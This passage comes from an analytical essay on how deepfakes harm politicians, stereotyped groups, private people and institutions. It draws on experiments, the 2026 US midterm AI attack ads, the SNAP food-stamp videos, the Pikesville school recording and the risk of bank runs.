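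The damage a fake does therefore depends on how far it changes viewers' beliefs, which plausibility affects, and on how bad its content would be if true. The claim that more plausible fakes do more harm is wrong, or at least incomplete. Among equally bad fakes, the most harmful should be those that viewers find neither typical of the target nor unthinkable. None of the experiments on real politicians tested this prediction, because none compared plausible and implausible fakes that would be equally damaging if true.

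Fakes probably do some damage without changing what viewers believe, which the model doesn't allow for. The best evidence is that fact-checks failed to repair Pelosi's and Buma's reputations, and that damage was mostly gone within days. Plausibility may matter more for harms that require people to act. Someone who rates a politician a point lower in a survey after an unpleasant video risks nothing. A party about to drop a candidate, or a voter about to switch sides, has more reason to ask whether the video is real.

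## Which politicians lose most from a fake?

A fake hurts a politician most when voters think it could be true and would care a lot if it were. Politicians differ on both counts because of their past statements, their gender and race, their party's reputation, and how well voters know them. Attackers also target some politicians far more often than others, so a politician who loses little from each fake may still lose the most overall.

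### Two Irish targets

Few experiments compare politicians. In one, Murphy and colleagues showed 443 people in Ireland homemade fakes of either Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. According to Hedrih, a video made with a paid service lowered people's wish to vote for Harris by 23% and an audio clip by 31%, while the fakes of McDonald did not affect voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues reported a largest fall of 20%, perhaps because they calculated it differently.

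Prior expectations could explain this result if people already half suspected Harris of what the story alleged but couldn't imagine it of McDonald. They could also have explained the opposite result, since a fake adds little for people who are already convinced of what it alleges. Harris and McDonald also differ in gender, party and office, and probably in how many participants would have voted for them before seeing the fake. That last difference matters because someone who would never vote for McDonald cannot become less willing to. With only two targets, any of these differences, or the difference between their stories, could have produced the result.

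The groups were also small. If the researchers spread 443 people evenly across two stories and three formats, each group had about 74 people, so the gap between 23% and 31% may be due to chance. The audio clip reduced support for Harris more than the paid video did, even though the paid video produced the most false memories. A quarter of its viewers remembered the invented event, compared with 14% for audio and the cheaper video and 6% for text.

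A larger study from the same university, with more than 2,000 participants, comes closer to a fair comparison because all its deepfakes were about the same subject, housing. Each showed Harris, McDonald or Micheál Martin, another government leader, saying something damaging. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories of interviews* reports that, on average across the three politicians, the videos lowered voting intention by 4% and the same stories in text lowered it by 13%. Separate figures for each politician would help to show whether McDonald is hard to damage or the story about her in the smaller experiment was just less damaging.

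### A record to quote from

A consistent record should make politicians less vulnerable to fakes that contradict it and more vulnerable to fakes that match it. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms seem to have assumed this. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico recites his own old posts, including one about "radicalised white men" (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026).

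*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes several more fakes. After reports about how much Jon Ossoff's campaign spent on hair and makeup, a group allied with Senate Republicans showed the Democratic senator from Georgia having beauty treatments. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor showed an AI-generated Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, boasting of fast-tracking data centres after taking millions in political contributions.

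These ads show what campaigns expect to work, which is weak evidence that it does. Campaigns may also choose real quotations because they are easier to defend when someone complains. When a fake Talarico speaks the real Talarico's words, the ad invents a scene but also tells some voters something true that they hadn't known. To find out how much the invented scene hurts him, researchers would have to compare the ad with one that only prints the quotations.

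Some of the scenes are also absurd. In an ad from Ken Paxton's campaign, Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis and draws on an open Bible in crayon. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) notes that Talarico did make the quoted remarks, though in a different context. A viewer could easily recognize that the scene is fake and still think the words sound like him, so asking whether viewers think the video is real would miss much of its effect.

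Research on ordinary scandals offers evidence about how much voters would mind if a fake's content were true, but the evidence is indirect because participants usually have no reason to doubt that the scandal happened. In one simulated congressional campaign, more than 1,700 Americans could read about two invented candidates. In some versions, the candidate from their own party had spent public money on his home and admitted it without remorse. The scandal reduced the estimated chance that they would vote for him from 72% to 57% if he held his party's usual positions, and from 73% to 42% if he had taken the other party's side on energy, guns, climate and taxes.

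If this carries over to fakes, viewers would more readily believe an out-of-character remark from politicians who often break with their party, and those politicians' own voters would be less forgiving of it. Few real politicians abandon their party on every major issue, though, so the effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory.

### Party image, and the voters most likely to take offence

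Voters who know little about a candidate can still judge a fake by the candidate's party. They should find a fake more plausible if it fits the party's reputation, but one that contradicts that reputation may do more damage if they believe it. For example, American voters tend to think of Democrats as the more compassionate party, so a Democrat who sneered at the poor would seem hypocritical as well as snobbish.

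Republican campaigns used the first approach in the midterms. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that AI let the campaigns show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This tactic would work best against candidates whom voters can't yet tell apart from the rest of their party.

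Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) tested the second in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*. They made a five-second deepfake of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat joking, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." In October 2019, they showed either the deepfake or the original clip to 278 people, about half of them Christians. Everyone in the deepfake group saw the same video, but the researchers counted Christians as the targeted audience because the joke was about their faith. The table shows how people rated the politician, from 1 to 7.

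| Viewers | After the original | After the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.62 | 4.31 |
| Not religious | 4.62 | 4.15 |
| Christian | 4.60 | 4.49 |
| Had not voted for his party | 4.54 | 4.12 |
| Had voted for his party | 4.95 | 4.89 |
| Had voted for his party and prayed at least weekly | 5.43 | 4.72 |

The deepfake lowered ratings mostly among non-religious viewers, whose ratings fell by about half a point. Christians' ratings hardly changed, even though they had the most reason to take offence. Few people suspected a forgery. Of the 84 participants who gave the deepfake a low score for credibility, only 12 said that someone had probably manipulated it, and many of the others complained about the politician or about politics in general.

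Dobber and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target a narrower group, devout Christians who had voted for the party. In this group, the 14 people who saw the deepfake rated the politician 0.7 points lower than the 10 who saw the original, and rated the party 6.07 out of 10 rather than 7.30. However, this comparison involves only 24 people, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. With the more usual two-sided test, the fall in the politician's rating would not be statistically significant, although the fall in the party's would.

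If, after the deepfake, devout party voters rated him 0.7 points lower while party voters as a whole barely changed their ratings, the remaining party voters must have rated him about 0.4 points higher. A joke about the crucifixion seems unlikely to have pleased them, so both changes may be largely due to chance.

Dobber and colleagues suggest that loyalty protected the politician among his own voters. Petrova describes the opposite pattern for the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes, which hurt their targets most among supporters. The two results may not conflict. The Dutch experiment included only 60 party voters, so the margin of error is wide enough that they could have reacted as strongly as everyone else. The Dutch fake was also much milder, and supporters might forgive a pun but not sympathy for people who had stormed the Capitol.

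The damage did not clearly spread to the party. Among all viewers, the party's rating was 4.46 after the deepfake and 4.76 after the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Men may lose more from each fake, but women face far more of them

Voters tend to expect more warmth from women in politics than from men, so they should find the pensioner remark less plausible but more shocking from a woman. Suppose viewers think a male politician is 24% likely to have made the remark and a female politician 12% likely, and R is 10. The video then raises belief by 52 points for the man and 46 for the woman. She would lose more than he would if viewers minded the remark 14% more coming from her, so we can't tell from expectations alone which of them is worse off.

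Research on ordinary scandals, which is again only indirect evidence, doesn't settle the matter either. Some studies found that voters punish women more than men, others that they punish women less or about equally. In some, scandals hurt women most on traits where voters expect them to be strong, such as compassion. In others, voters were more lenient towards women whose scandals didn't fit the stereotype. In the simulated campaign, men lost 11 points and women 12 for misusing public money, on a scale that compared them with their opponent. For taking the other party's positions, without any scandal, women lost 11 points and men 3, but that gap could be due to chance.

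*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* provides direct evidence on sexual images from a preregistered experiment with 1,904 participants in the United States. Participants saw a mock social media feed with an explicit, private or control image of an invented male or female politician. After seeing the explicit image, they liked the politician less, thought the politician less trustworthy, competent and suited to lead, and were less willing to vote for them. Male politicians were harmed more than female politicians, which the researchers had not expected.

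Non-sexual fakes also do damage. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos harmed an innocent politician whether they suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The surprising difference between men and women may arise because viewers know how many sexual fakes of women exist. Suppose an explicit image is 10 times as likely to appear if a man posed for one as if he didn't (R = 10), because an image of a man who posed is nine times as likely to be a genuine leak as a fake. If forgers make 70 times as many fakes of women and genuine leaks are equally common, R for a woman is only about 1.1. An image that raised belief that a man had posed from 5% to 34% should then leave the same belief about a woman below 6%.

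Viewers may also blame men and women differently for the same image. They might assume that a man sent it to someone who didn't want it, but that a woman is the victim of whoever posted it. *Gendered Perceptions and the Costs of Political Toxicity* offers some indirect support from experiments in four democracies. Politicians and citizens judged hostile messages to women politicians as more toxic than equivalent messages to men, and more often attributed them to prejudice. Viewers who see an attack as prejudice may sympathise with its target.

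Even if each fake harms men more, women are worse off overall because they are much more likely to be targeted. *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, by the American Sunlight Project, which studies online harms, reports 35,239 mentions of 26 members on eleven websites that host sexual deepfakes. The 26 included nearly one in six of the women in Congress but only one man, or one in 386. The ratio between these rates is imprecise because it depends on a single man, but it is clearly very large, and the organisation puts it at 70. At that ratio, a sexual fake would have to harm a man more than 70 times as much as a woman for the average man in Congress to be worse off than the average woman.

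Shultz's later study, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, found a similar pattern. Shultz searched about two dozen such sites for the names of roughly 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. In the preliminary results, gender was by far the strongest predictor of who appeared there, while age, seniority and migration background predicted little. Legislators appeared less often in countries that explicitly ban such images. Shultz works for the American Sunlight Project and used a similar method, so these results aren't fully independent confirmation.

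Party made no clear difference in Congress either, which suggests that a politician's reputation has little effect on whether she becomes the target of a sexual fake. The people who make these images don't need anyone to believe them. Visitors to a site for deepfake pornography presumably know the images are fake, and the images may humiliate or frighten a woman without changing voters' opinions of her. Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Fact check*, report that such images are discouraging women from political life. They name Kamala Harris, Claudia Sheinbaum and Ursula von der Leyen among those affected, along with Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who spoke out in May 2026 after one spread widely. Surveys of voters would not detect women leaving politics for this reason.

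### Race, religion and obscurity

There is much less evidence about race. Apart from Barack Obama, the real politicians in the main deepfake experiments are white. If expectations matter, a fake that uses a stereotype should be most credible to viewers who know only the target's name and background. An ad in Michigan's Senate race put the Democratic candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, who is Muslim, in a fabricated family photograph with four women in niqabs. Another scene showed him playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America". Solender reports that the group behind the ad called it "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in records about people associated with him.

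Viewers who hold the stereotype most firmly would probably be the first to believe the fake ad, but many of them would never have voted for El-Sayed. It could do more damage among voters who have no fixed view of him and think the scene is just about possible.

The same reasoning applies to little-known politicians in general. Voters have no record to compare a fake with, so their priors are more likely to fall in the middle range, where a recording shifts belief most. The invented politicians in the experiments did lose support, or came to seem guilty, after a single fake. But researchers measured those effects on different scales from those used for Pelosi or von der Leyen, so we can't conclude that unknown politicians lose more. Researchers could test this directly by giving half the participants a detailed biography of an invented politician and the other half only a name, then showing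 everyone the same fake.

Amacher, Banner and colleagues show in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* that people have little basis for judging whether a video is real when the speaker has no record. They used real and synthetic videos about an invented ballot measure, so nobody could have known the speaker's position on it. Of the 632 participants, those who saw a synthetic video identified it correctly only 16.4% of the time, even after learning that it might be fake, and 58.7% thought it was real.

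Obscurity can also make a denial less believable. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol suggested that AI could have imitated the voices in a recording of him and two other men discussing the 2018 revolution. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), some people replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking him. In terms of the model, they assumed a high R because they thought a fake of him was very unlikely. Others pointed to his bad reputation.

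More people will watch and share a fake of a famous politician, but journalists will also expose it faster. A candidate for the House of Representatives has less of that protection. In Kentucky, a group backing the Republican Ralph Alvarado ran several AI-generated clips of his Democratic opponent, Zach Dembo. Some voters in the district may never have seen Dembo before watching such a clip.

### Who appears in fakes, and how many are meant to deceive

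Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) analysed 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote for *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They count any AI-generated image as a deepfake, including jokes and decoration. Their detector classed 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, about half of which were harmless or unrelated to politics. Politically harmful deepfakes received only 0.1% of all views on X, but realistic fabrications, which imitate news pictures, drew more views than most other kinds of political deepfake. The researchers recorded what the images were for and who shared them, but not which politicians they showed, so we can't tell from their data whom the fabrications harmed.

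Wack and colleagues classified deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, using the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. More of these deepfakes were flattering than hostile: 43.5% were openly unreal praise, 10.1% realistic praise and 34.8% openly unreal mockery. The remaining 11.6% were realistic and negative, but that is only about eight deepfakes, too few to say whether forgers prefer women, outsiders or any other sort of candidate. Well-known politicians can also release realistic attacks, as Andrew Cuomo's team did against Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 race for mayor of New York.

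By the 2026 midterms, hostile fakes had become a regular part of paid advertising. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 164 ads made or altered with AI, costing just under $80 million. By 11 October, it had counted 220, costing $137 million. These totals include ads with any AI visuals, not only fakes of real people. One ad in the New York governor's race, for example, shows a Tooth Fairy struggling to find cash to give to children.

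Wesleyan Media Project's September count, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), found that Republican candidates and groups supporting them had sponsored 80% of the ads that used AI, and that 69% of all such ads didn't disclose it. Democrats were probably targeted more often because the Republican side chose to use AI more, but that doesn't mean a Democrat loses more from each fake than a Republican would.

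Paid advertising also makes the Canadian figures less reassuring. Most deepfakes on social media reached few people, but a campaign can buy an audience for its fake and show it repeatedly until election day. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal wrote that the electoral impact of these ads was yet to be seen. Comparing results in places with many of these ads and places with few would not be enough to measure their impact, because campaigns spend most where the race is already close.

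## Do stereotypes make fakes about groups and private people more harmful?

Viewers can compare a fake of a politician with the politician's record, and the politician can deny it. Neither is possible when the clip shows an invented person, such as an AI-generated woman shouting about her benefits in a supermarket. Viewers can judge that clip only by what they think people like her do, so their stereotype of the group serves as their prior expectation.

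The pensioner video harms one man, because people who believe it think less of him. Viewers who believe the supermarket clip will never meet the woman in it, so it does harm only if it changes what they think of people on benefits.

An ideal reasoner would hardly change that opinion even if the clip were genuine. About 42 million Americans receive food assistance. If one in 100,000 of them cheated and bragged about it, that would be 420 people, enough to supply a viral video. If one in 100 did, it would be 420,000. Such a clip would probably turn up in either case, so R is close to 1 for the claim that cheating is common. Many clips of unconnected people would be better evidence if real, but forgers can now produce many cheaply.

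Real viewers may well generalise from one vivid example, and exposing the fake then does little to help the group. Suppose someone who was 90% sure that cheating is common treats the clip as good evidence and becomes 99% sure. Learning that it was fake should return them to 90%, their level before they saw it. To lower their belief further, they would need evidence about real recipients.

### The food-stamp videos of 2025

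In autumn 2025, during a US government shutdown, the Trump administration withheld payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps. AI-generated videos of supposed recipients soon spread online. *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, a bulletin from the health research organisation KFF, reports that the videos mostly showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits without working. Several gained millions of views within days, although many had noticeable flaws, such as speech that did not match the lips.

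In one clip made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, a woman says she sells $2,000 worth of food stamps for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. The clip had more than 1.7 million views, according to AfroTech's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Depicts Black Woman Selling Food Stamps For Cash*. Mila Joy, a right-wing influencer with over 427,000 followers, responded, "What an absolute SCAM."

The videos also fooled Fox News, which published a story dated 31 October with the headline "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown". WJBC's *Social media mocks Fox for falling for AI videos* (2025) reports that Fox later added an editor's note and rewrote the headline to say that the viral videos were made with AI. The new headline is accurate but gives no information about how real recipients behave.

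Real recipients differ from those shown in the videos. KFF notes that many work or are looking for work, and that more than 98% of recipients were eligible. White people are the largest group. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online — And Everyone Should Be Alarmed* calls them the majority, but gives a figure of 44.6% for adults in 2020.

Some people spread the videos without believing they are real. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) describes a user who recognized a video as fake but still encouraged others to share it because it supported their views on food-stamp fraud. People who are that certain treat the clip as an illustration of their view rather than evidence for it, so showing that it is fake is unlikely to change their mind.

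The videos fitted the "welfare queen" stereotype of poor people, especially Black women, who live well by cheating the benefits system. The videos fooled at least one newsroom despite their flaws, as we would expect if people check plausible clips less carefully. But nobody measured how many viewers believed them, and the view counts include people who were laughing at the clips or were shocked by the racism. We also don't know how much the stereotype added to their credibility, because nobody compared them with similar clips of another group, such as elderly white men. Many of those who were fooled may also have wanted the clips to be true.

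The political effect is just as uncertain. The American Prospect (2025) writes that the stereotype served to justify the pause in benefits and "proved effective". But the stereotype also appeared in politicians' statements and the news, so we can't tell what the videos contributed.

KFF did measure belief in another false claim about a group during the shutdown, that undocumented immigrants can buy health insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Only 14% of Americans believed it, while 47% knew it was false and 39% were unsure. If belief shifts most when prior expectations are middling, a fake video on this subject would most affect those who were unsure.

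### What experiments have tested

Few experiments vary the race, religion or nationality of the person in a fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, lists eight studies in which deepfakes affected people's beliefs. Six of them concern the format of the message, politicians, or trust in genuine information.

*Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences* describes a closer test by Haut and colleagues. They played the same recording with a photograph of either a Black or a white person, and the photograph made no difference to how many participants thought the speaker was telling the truth. But more participants believed a South Asian speaker when the researchers altered the video to make the speaker look whiter. The study tested whether people trust a speaker, not whether they believe that someone did what a fake shows. Prejudice could affect the two in opposite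 ways, because viewers who distrust a group may doubt an accusation made by one of its members but readily believe an accusation against one.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that their British participants believed the deepfake witness more when she had an Indian accent because people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. Among participants who had received no warning, those who suspected a fake tended to think the accused politician less guilty, with a correlation of −0.24 when the witness sounded British and −0.10 when she sounded Indian. With about 250 people in each group, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, fakes of minorities could be especially convincing to people outside those groups, because the fakes can draw on a stereotype and their flaws are harder to hear.

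Stereotypes also affect which images people make and use. For *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and found that these tools reproduced and amplified stereotypes about sex and race. In five experiments with 2,994 American adults, people were more likely to choose a stereotyped image when more of the options were stereotyped. Making them aware of the problem did not stop them choosing stereotypes they thought harmless, but could lead them to avoid ones they thought harmful.

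These experiments measured choices, not belief in fakes, but they suggest that someone could unintentionally make a stereotyped fake by asking for a video of a food-stamp recipient and accepting what the tool produces.

The link between sexism and belief in the invented Warren scandals is still the best evidence that prejudice makes a fake more credible. This evidence is only indirect, because Warren is famous and sexist viewers may have wanted the scandals to be true. Researchers could test the effect of a stereotype by asking participants how common they think a behaviour is in different groups, then showing the same invented scene of that behaviour with people from each group.

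### The Pikesville recording

Few people know a private person's record. Friends and colleagues can judge a fake by what they know of the person, but strangers have to judge it by what they expect of people with the same job or background.

In January 2024 a fake recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish people in the community. Eiswert had worked in the county's schools for 27 years, according to FOP Lodge 4's *'Life will never be the same'*. Police said that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, made the recording in retaliation after Eiswert began looking into improper payments, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

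BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* describes why people believed the fake recording of Eiswert. One version was heading for two million views within hours, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, so most viewers can't have known him. Alfie Malone, a Black man from Baltimore, told the BBC that the recording felt true because it reminded him of racism he had experienced at school and work. He thought, "this is probably the way people really actually feel about us."

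Malone also compared the recording with genuine ones of Eiswert, found that they sounded the same, and shared it. That was a sensible check, but a good voice clone passes it as easily as a real recording. The forger worked at the school, so the recording also mentioned staff by name and used school jargon, which listeners could reasonably have thought a forger wouldn't know.

Malone based his expectation on experience, so it would be unfair to call it a prejudice. But even a reasonable expectation about people in general can be badly wrong about one person. Suppose a stranger thinks that one principal in ten would say such things in private. After hearing the recording, the stranger should think it 53% likely that Eiswert said them if R is 10, and 92% likely if R is 100.

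Many listeners probably assumed a high R, because it seemed so unlikely that anyone would fake a recording of a school principal. Kristen Griffith, who covered the story, had not come across a claim that such a recording was AI-generated until Eiswert's union made one. With an R of 100, a colleague who thought there was only a 1% chance that Eiswert would say such things would also reach 50%. Education Week (2024) reports that the school's community was divided over whether the recording was real.

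Eiswert went on paid leave and received threats. He later sued, claiming that the district removed him from his post although his union had given it forensic experts' findings that the recording was fraudulent, according to K-12 Dive. The recording also mentioned the assistant principal, Kathryn Albert. She says in her own lawsuit that parents and students accused her of racism and that she received threats online, The Banner reports.

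In April 2024 police announced that the recording was fake. Darien later entered an Alford plea, in which he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors could convict him, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Eiswert settled his lawsuit and now runs another school. Months after the announcement, a local woman, Sharon, told the BBC how much the remarks had upset her. When her husband reminded her that the recording was fake, she said she had since learned it was AI-generated but was still angry.

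Sharon's anger might be the kind of belief echo Thorson described. But the BBC suggests that the recording continued to affect people because it matched real experiences of racism and discrimination, and a correction doesn't change those experiences.

This is a single case, and it became known because so many people believed the recording. Fakes of teachers that fool nobody rarely make the news, so we can't infer from this case how often private people are harmed this way.

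An experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky gives some further evidence that people believe fakes about strangers. They showed British participants a video in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, confesses to eating meat. Even participants who had first read that it was a deepfake leaned towards believing that someone had seen her eating a burger, averaging 1.04 on a scale from −3 to 3. They may have expected influencers to be hypocrites, or accepted the story they were given. All the participants heard the confession, so the experiment can't show what they would have thought of her without it.

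### Harm that does not depend on belief

The Pikesville recording did most of its damage because people believed it, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. Flynn (2025), in *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, notes that victims have included schoolgirls and female teachers in several countries.

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia about how they judge this harm. Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nude images, of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The researchers told participants that the image was entirely AI-generated, but asked them to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from the person's social media page, used an app to "undress" them, and shared the result. Participants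 then rated the harm to the victim from 1 to 5.

| | Harm from creating the image | Harm from sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Female victims | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Male victims | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Black victims | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| East Asian victims | 4.13 | 4.15 |
| White victims | 4.12 | 4.18 |
| Ratings by women | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Ratings by men | 3.98 | 4.01 |

Participants thought such images were very harmful, even though they knew this one was fake. They also rated creating the image as almost as harmful as sharing it, which suggests that they weren't thinking mainly of people who might be deceived. However, they had already read that the image was shared, so they may not have fully separated creating it from sharing it.

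Participants in a study by Eaton and colleagues thought women were harmed slightly more than men, but the victim's race made no clear difference overall. American participants, however, rated the harm of creating the image lower for the Black woman (3.78) than for the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this lower rating from stereotypes of Black women as promiscuous and less vulnerable. They found no such clear difference for sharing the image, or among British or Australian participants. They also tested many combinations, so the result needs replication.

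If the result holds up, stereotypes can also make a fake more harmful even when everyone knows the image is fake. The stereotype makes observers take the victim's suffering less seriously, so they may be less willing to help her. But the study measured only what observers thought, not how much victims suffered or whether anyone helped them.

Eaton and colleagues also expected participants to blame women more than men for the images, but found no clear difference. However, interviews with 15 women aged 18 to 45 in Bangladesh suggest that people there are more likely to blame women than men, even when they know the material is fake (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, 2026). One woman said that if a deepfake of a girl goes viral, everyone thinks the girl must be "bad", whereas people excuse a boy.

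Riya, a 23-year-old student whose name the researchers changed, was active in several student organisations. Other students put her face into sexually explicit images and circulated them. People pressured her to resign from every organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She did not go to the police because she thought they couldn't identify the culprits, and she feared media attention and retaliation.

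The study had only 15 participants, so it can't show how common such treatment is, and some of the women described what they feared rather than what had happened to them. Riya's account also leaves unclear whether the people who pressured her knew the images were fake.

Still, the interviews suggest why proving that an image is fake may not clear a woman's name. One participant said that police ask victims why they had shared their photos on social media. A woman blamed for sharing her photos really did share them, so she can still be blamed even if the sexual image is fake. Eaton and colleagues asked about the same attitude, for example whether the victim shouldn't have posed for the original photograph. Average agreement with such statements about the image's creation was 2.58 out of 5 in the United States, 2.26 in the United Kingdom and 2.32 in Australia. The attitude is not confined to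 Bangladesh, though most participants in these three countries seem to have rejected it.

A family may also punish a daughter because they worry about what the neighbours will believe. Her parents could know that the image is fake and still take her out of university to protect the family's reputation. The harm then depends on what her parents expect other people to believe. Convincing the parents that the image is fake would not help her unless they thought the neighbours could be convinced too.

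A fake can humiliate people and make them feel violated even if nobody believes it. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that a sexual deepfake can wrong someone even if it causes no harm. Kirkpatrick imagines a man making a sexual deepfake of a woman that neither she nor anyone else can find out about. Her reputation and feelings are unaffected, yet many people would say that he has wronged her. Kirkpatrick's explanation is that people have a right to decide what others do with their likeness, and that violating this right wrongs them, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without damaging anything.

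Kirkpatrick rejects the objection that a private deepfake is no worse than a sexual fantasy, arguing that a fantasy stays in the imagination, while a deepfake uses the woman's own images to make a false representation of her. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will remain unconvinced. If the argument is right, a deepfake can wrong someone even if it is implausible.

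## Which institutions are most exposed to fakes?

Fakes harm institutions mainly by changing what people believe or do. A bank needs customers to trust it with their money, and an election authority needs the public to accept its results. Unlike an institution, a person can also be humiliated by a fake that nobody believes.

Suppose a fake clip shows an election worker shredding ballots. A viewer who distrusts the election authority might already think it 40% likely that its staff do such things, while a viewer who trusts it might think it 2% likely. If R is 10, the clip raises belief to 87% for the first viewer and 17% for the second, so a distrusted authority is easier to defame. But the trusting viewer has more trust to lose. If she were certain the clip was true, she might lower her rating of the authority by 6 points out of 10, while the distrustful viewer, whose rating is already low,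 might lower his by only 2. The damage, which is the rise in belief multiplied by that loss, is about 0.9 points for each viewer.

The two effects balance here only because of the numbers chosen. As with politicians, once viewers know fakes are common, more of the damage should fall on targets people already distrust.

Trust may also make people more willing to excuse a failure. Someone who trusts the authority may blame only the worker in the clip, while someone who distrusts it may blame the whole organisation. If so, the trusting viewer would take off fewer than 6 points, and the trusted authority would have less to lose than predicted.

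### A collapsed bridge in Detroit and in Singapore

Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, came fairly close to testing this. In June 2023 they recruited 303 people in the United States and 310 in Singapore. They showed some of them, chosen at random, a social media post with an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge, and showed the others nothing. The bridge was supposedly in Detroit for the Americans and in western Singapore for the Singaporeans. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

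| Average distrust | Saw nothing | Saw the collapsed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.19 | 3.48 |
| Singapore | 2.51 | 2.46 |

In the American sample, people who saw the picture were more distrustful than those who did not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). This means the average American who saw it was more distrustful than about 59% of those who did not. In Singapore the picture had no detectable effect.

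The results seem to support the idea that distrusted institutions are easier to defame, since Singaporeans trusted their government more to begin with. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this trust protected the government, but they also offer two explanations that would apply even if it were unpopular. Singapore is small enough that some participants may have known no such bridge had fallen, and its infrastructure fails so rarely that a collapse would seem unlikely.

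The difference between the countries could be due to chance. Finding an effect in one country and none in the other does not show that the two effects differ. Here they differ by 0.34 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.39 implied by the reported statistics.

The researchers measured trust only after showing the picture, so they could not check whether Americans who were already the most distrustful reacted most. They also did not report whether participants believed the picture. Because the control group saw nothing, a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge might have had the same effect. More educated Americans seemed to react less, but that result was borderline, and scores on a reasoning test made no difference.

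This is far less evidence than exists on politicians. The largest experiment on political deepfakes had 5,724 participants, and other experiments compared several scripts for the same politician. Ringdahl (2025) also tested whether deepfakes lower trust in US government institutions. But it had only 104 participants, and a study that small would miss an effect of 0.24 more than half the time.

### Why a false rumour can empty a sound bank

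Banks lend out most of the money people deposit, so no bank can repay everyone at once. A bank with 100 customers who have £10,000 each might keep £200,000 in cash and lend out the other £800,000. If it had to sell those loans in a hurry, it might get only 70% of their value, or £560,000. It could then repay 76 customers, and the last 24 would get nothing.

If a fake video shows a bank's chief executive admitting that the money is gone, a customer who knows it is fake could still lose £10,000 by waiting while enough others withdraw. Withdrawing might cost her £50 in lost interest, so she is better off withdrawing if she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance of such a run.

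A customer who sees a fake video about her bank might withdraw her money even if she doesn't think other customers believe the video. She only has to expect them to withdraw, and they might do so because they expect the same of everyone else. Economists call this a self-fulfilling run, and the best-known model of it is Diamond and Dybvig's, from 1983. The forger's success depends on how plausible customers think the video will seem to other people, so a bank's public reputation may matter more than what each customer privately thinks of it.

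Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to join a bank run, because insured customers get their money back even if the bank fails. Banks with many large, uninsured deposits are therefore the most exposed. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, where most of the money was above the insured limit, withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

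*Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes a British survey in which the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed people AI-generated news and social media posts about banks. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% of the 500 UK residents surveyed said they were extremely likely to move their money afterwards, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. The firms estimated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits.

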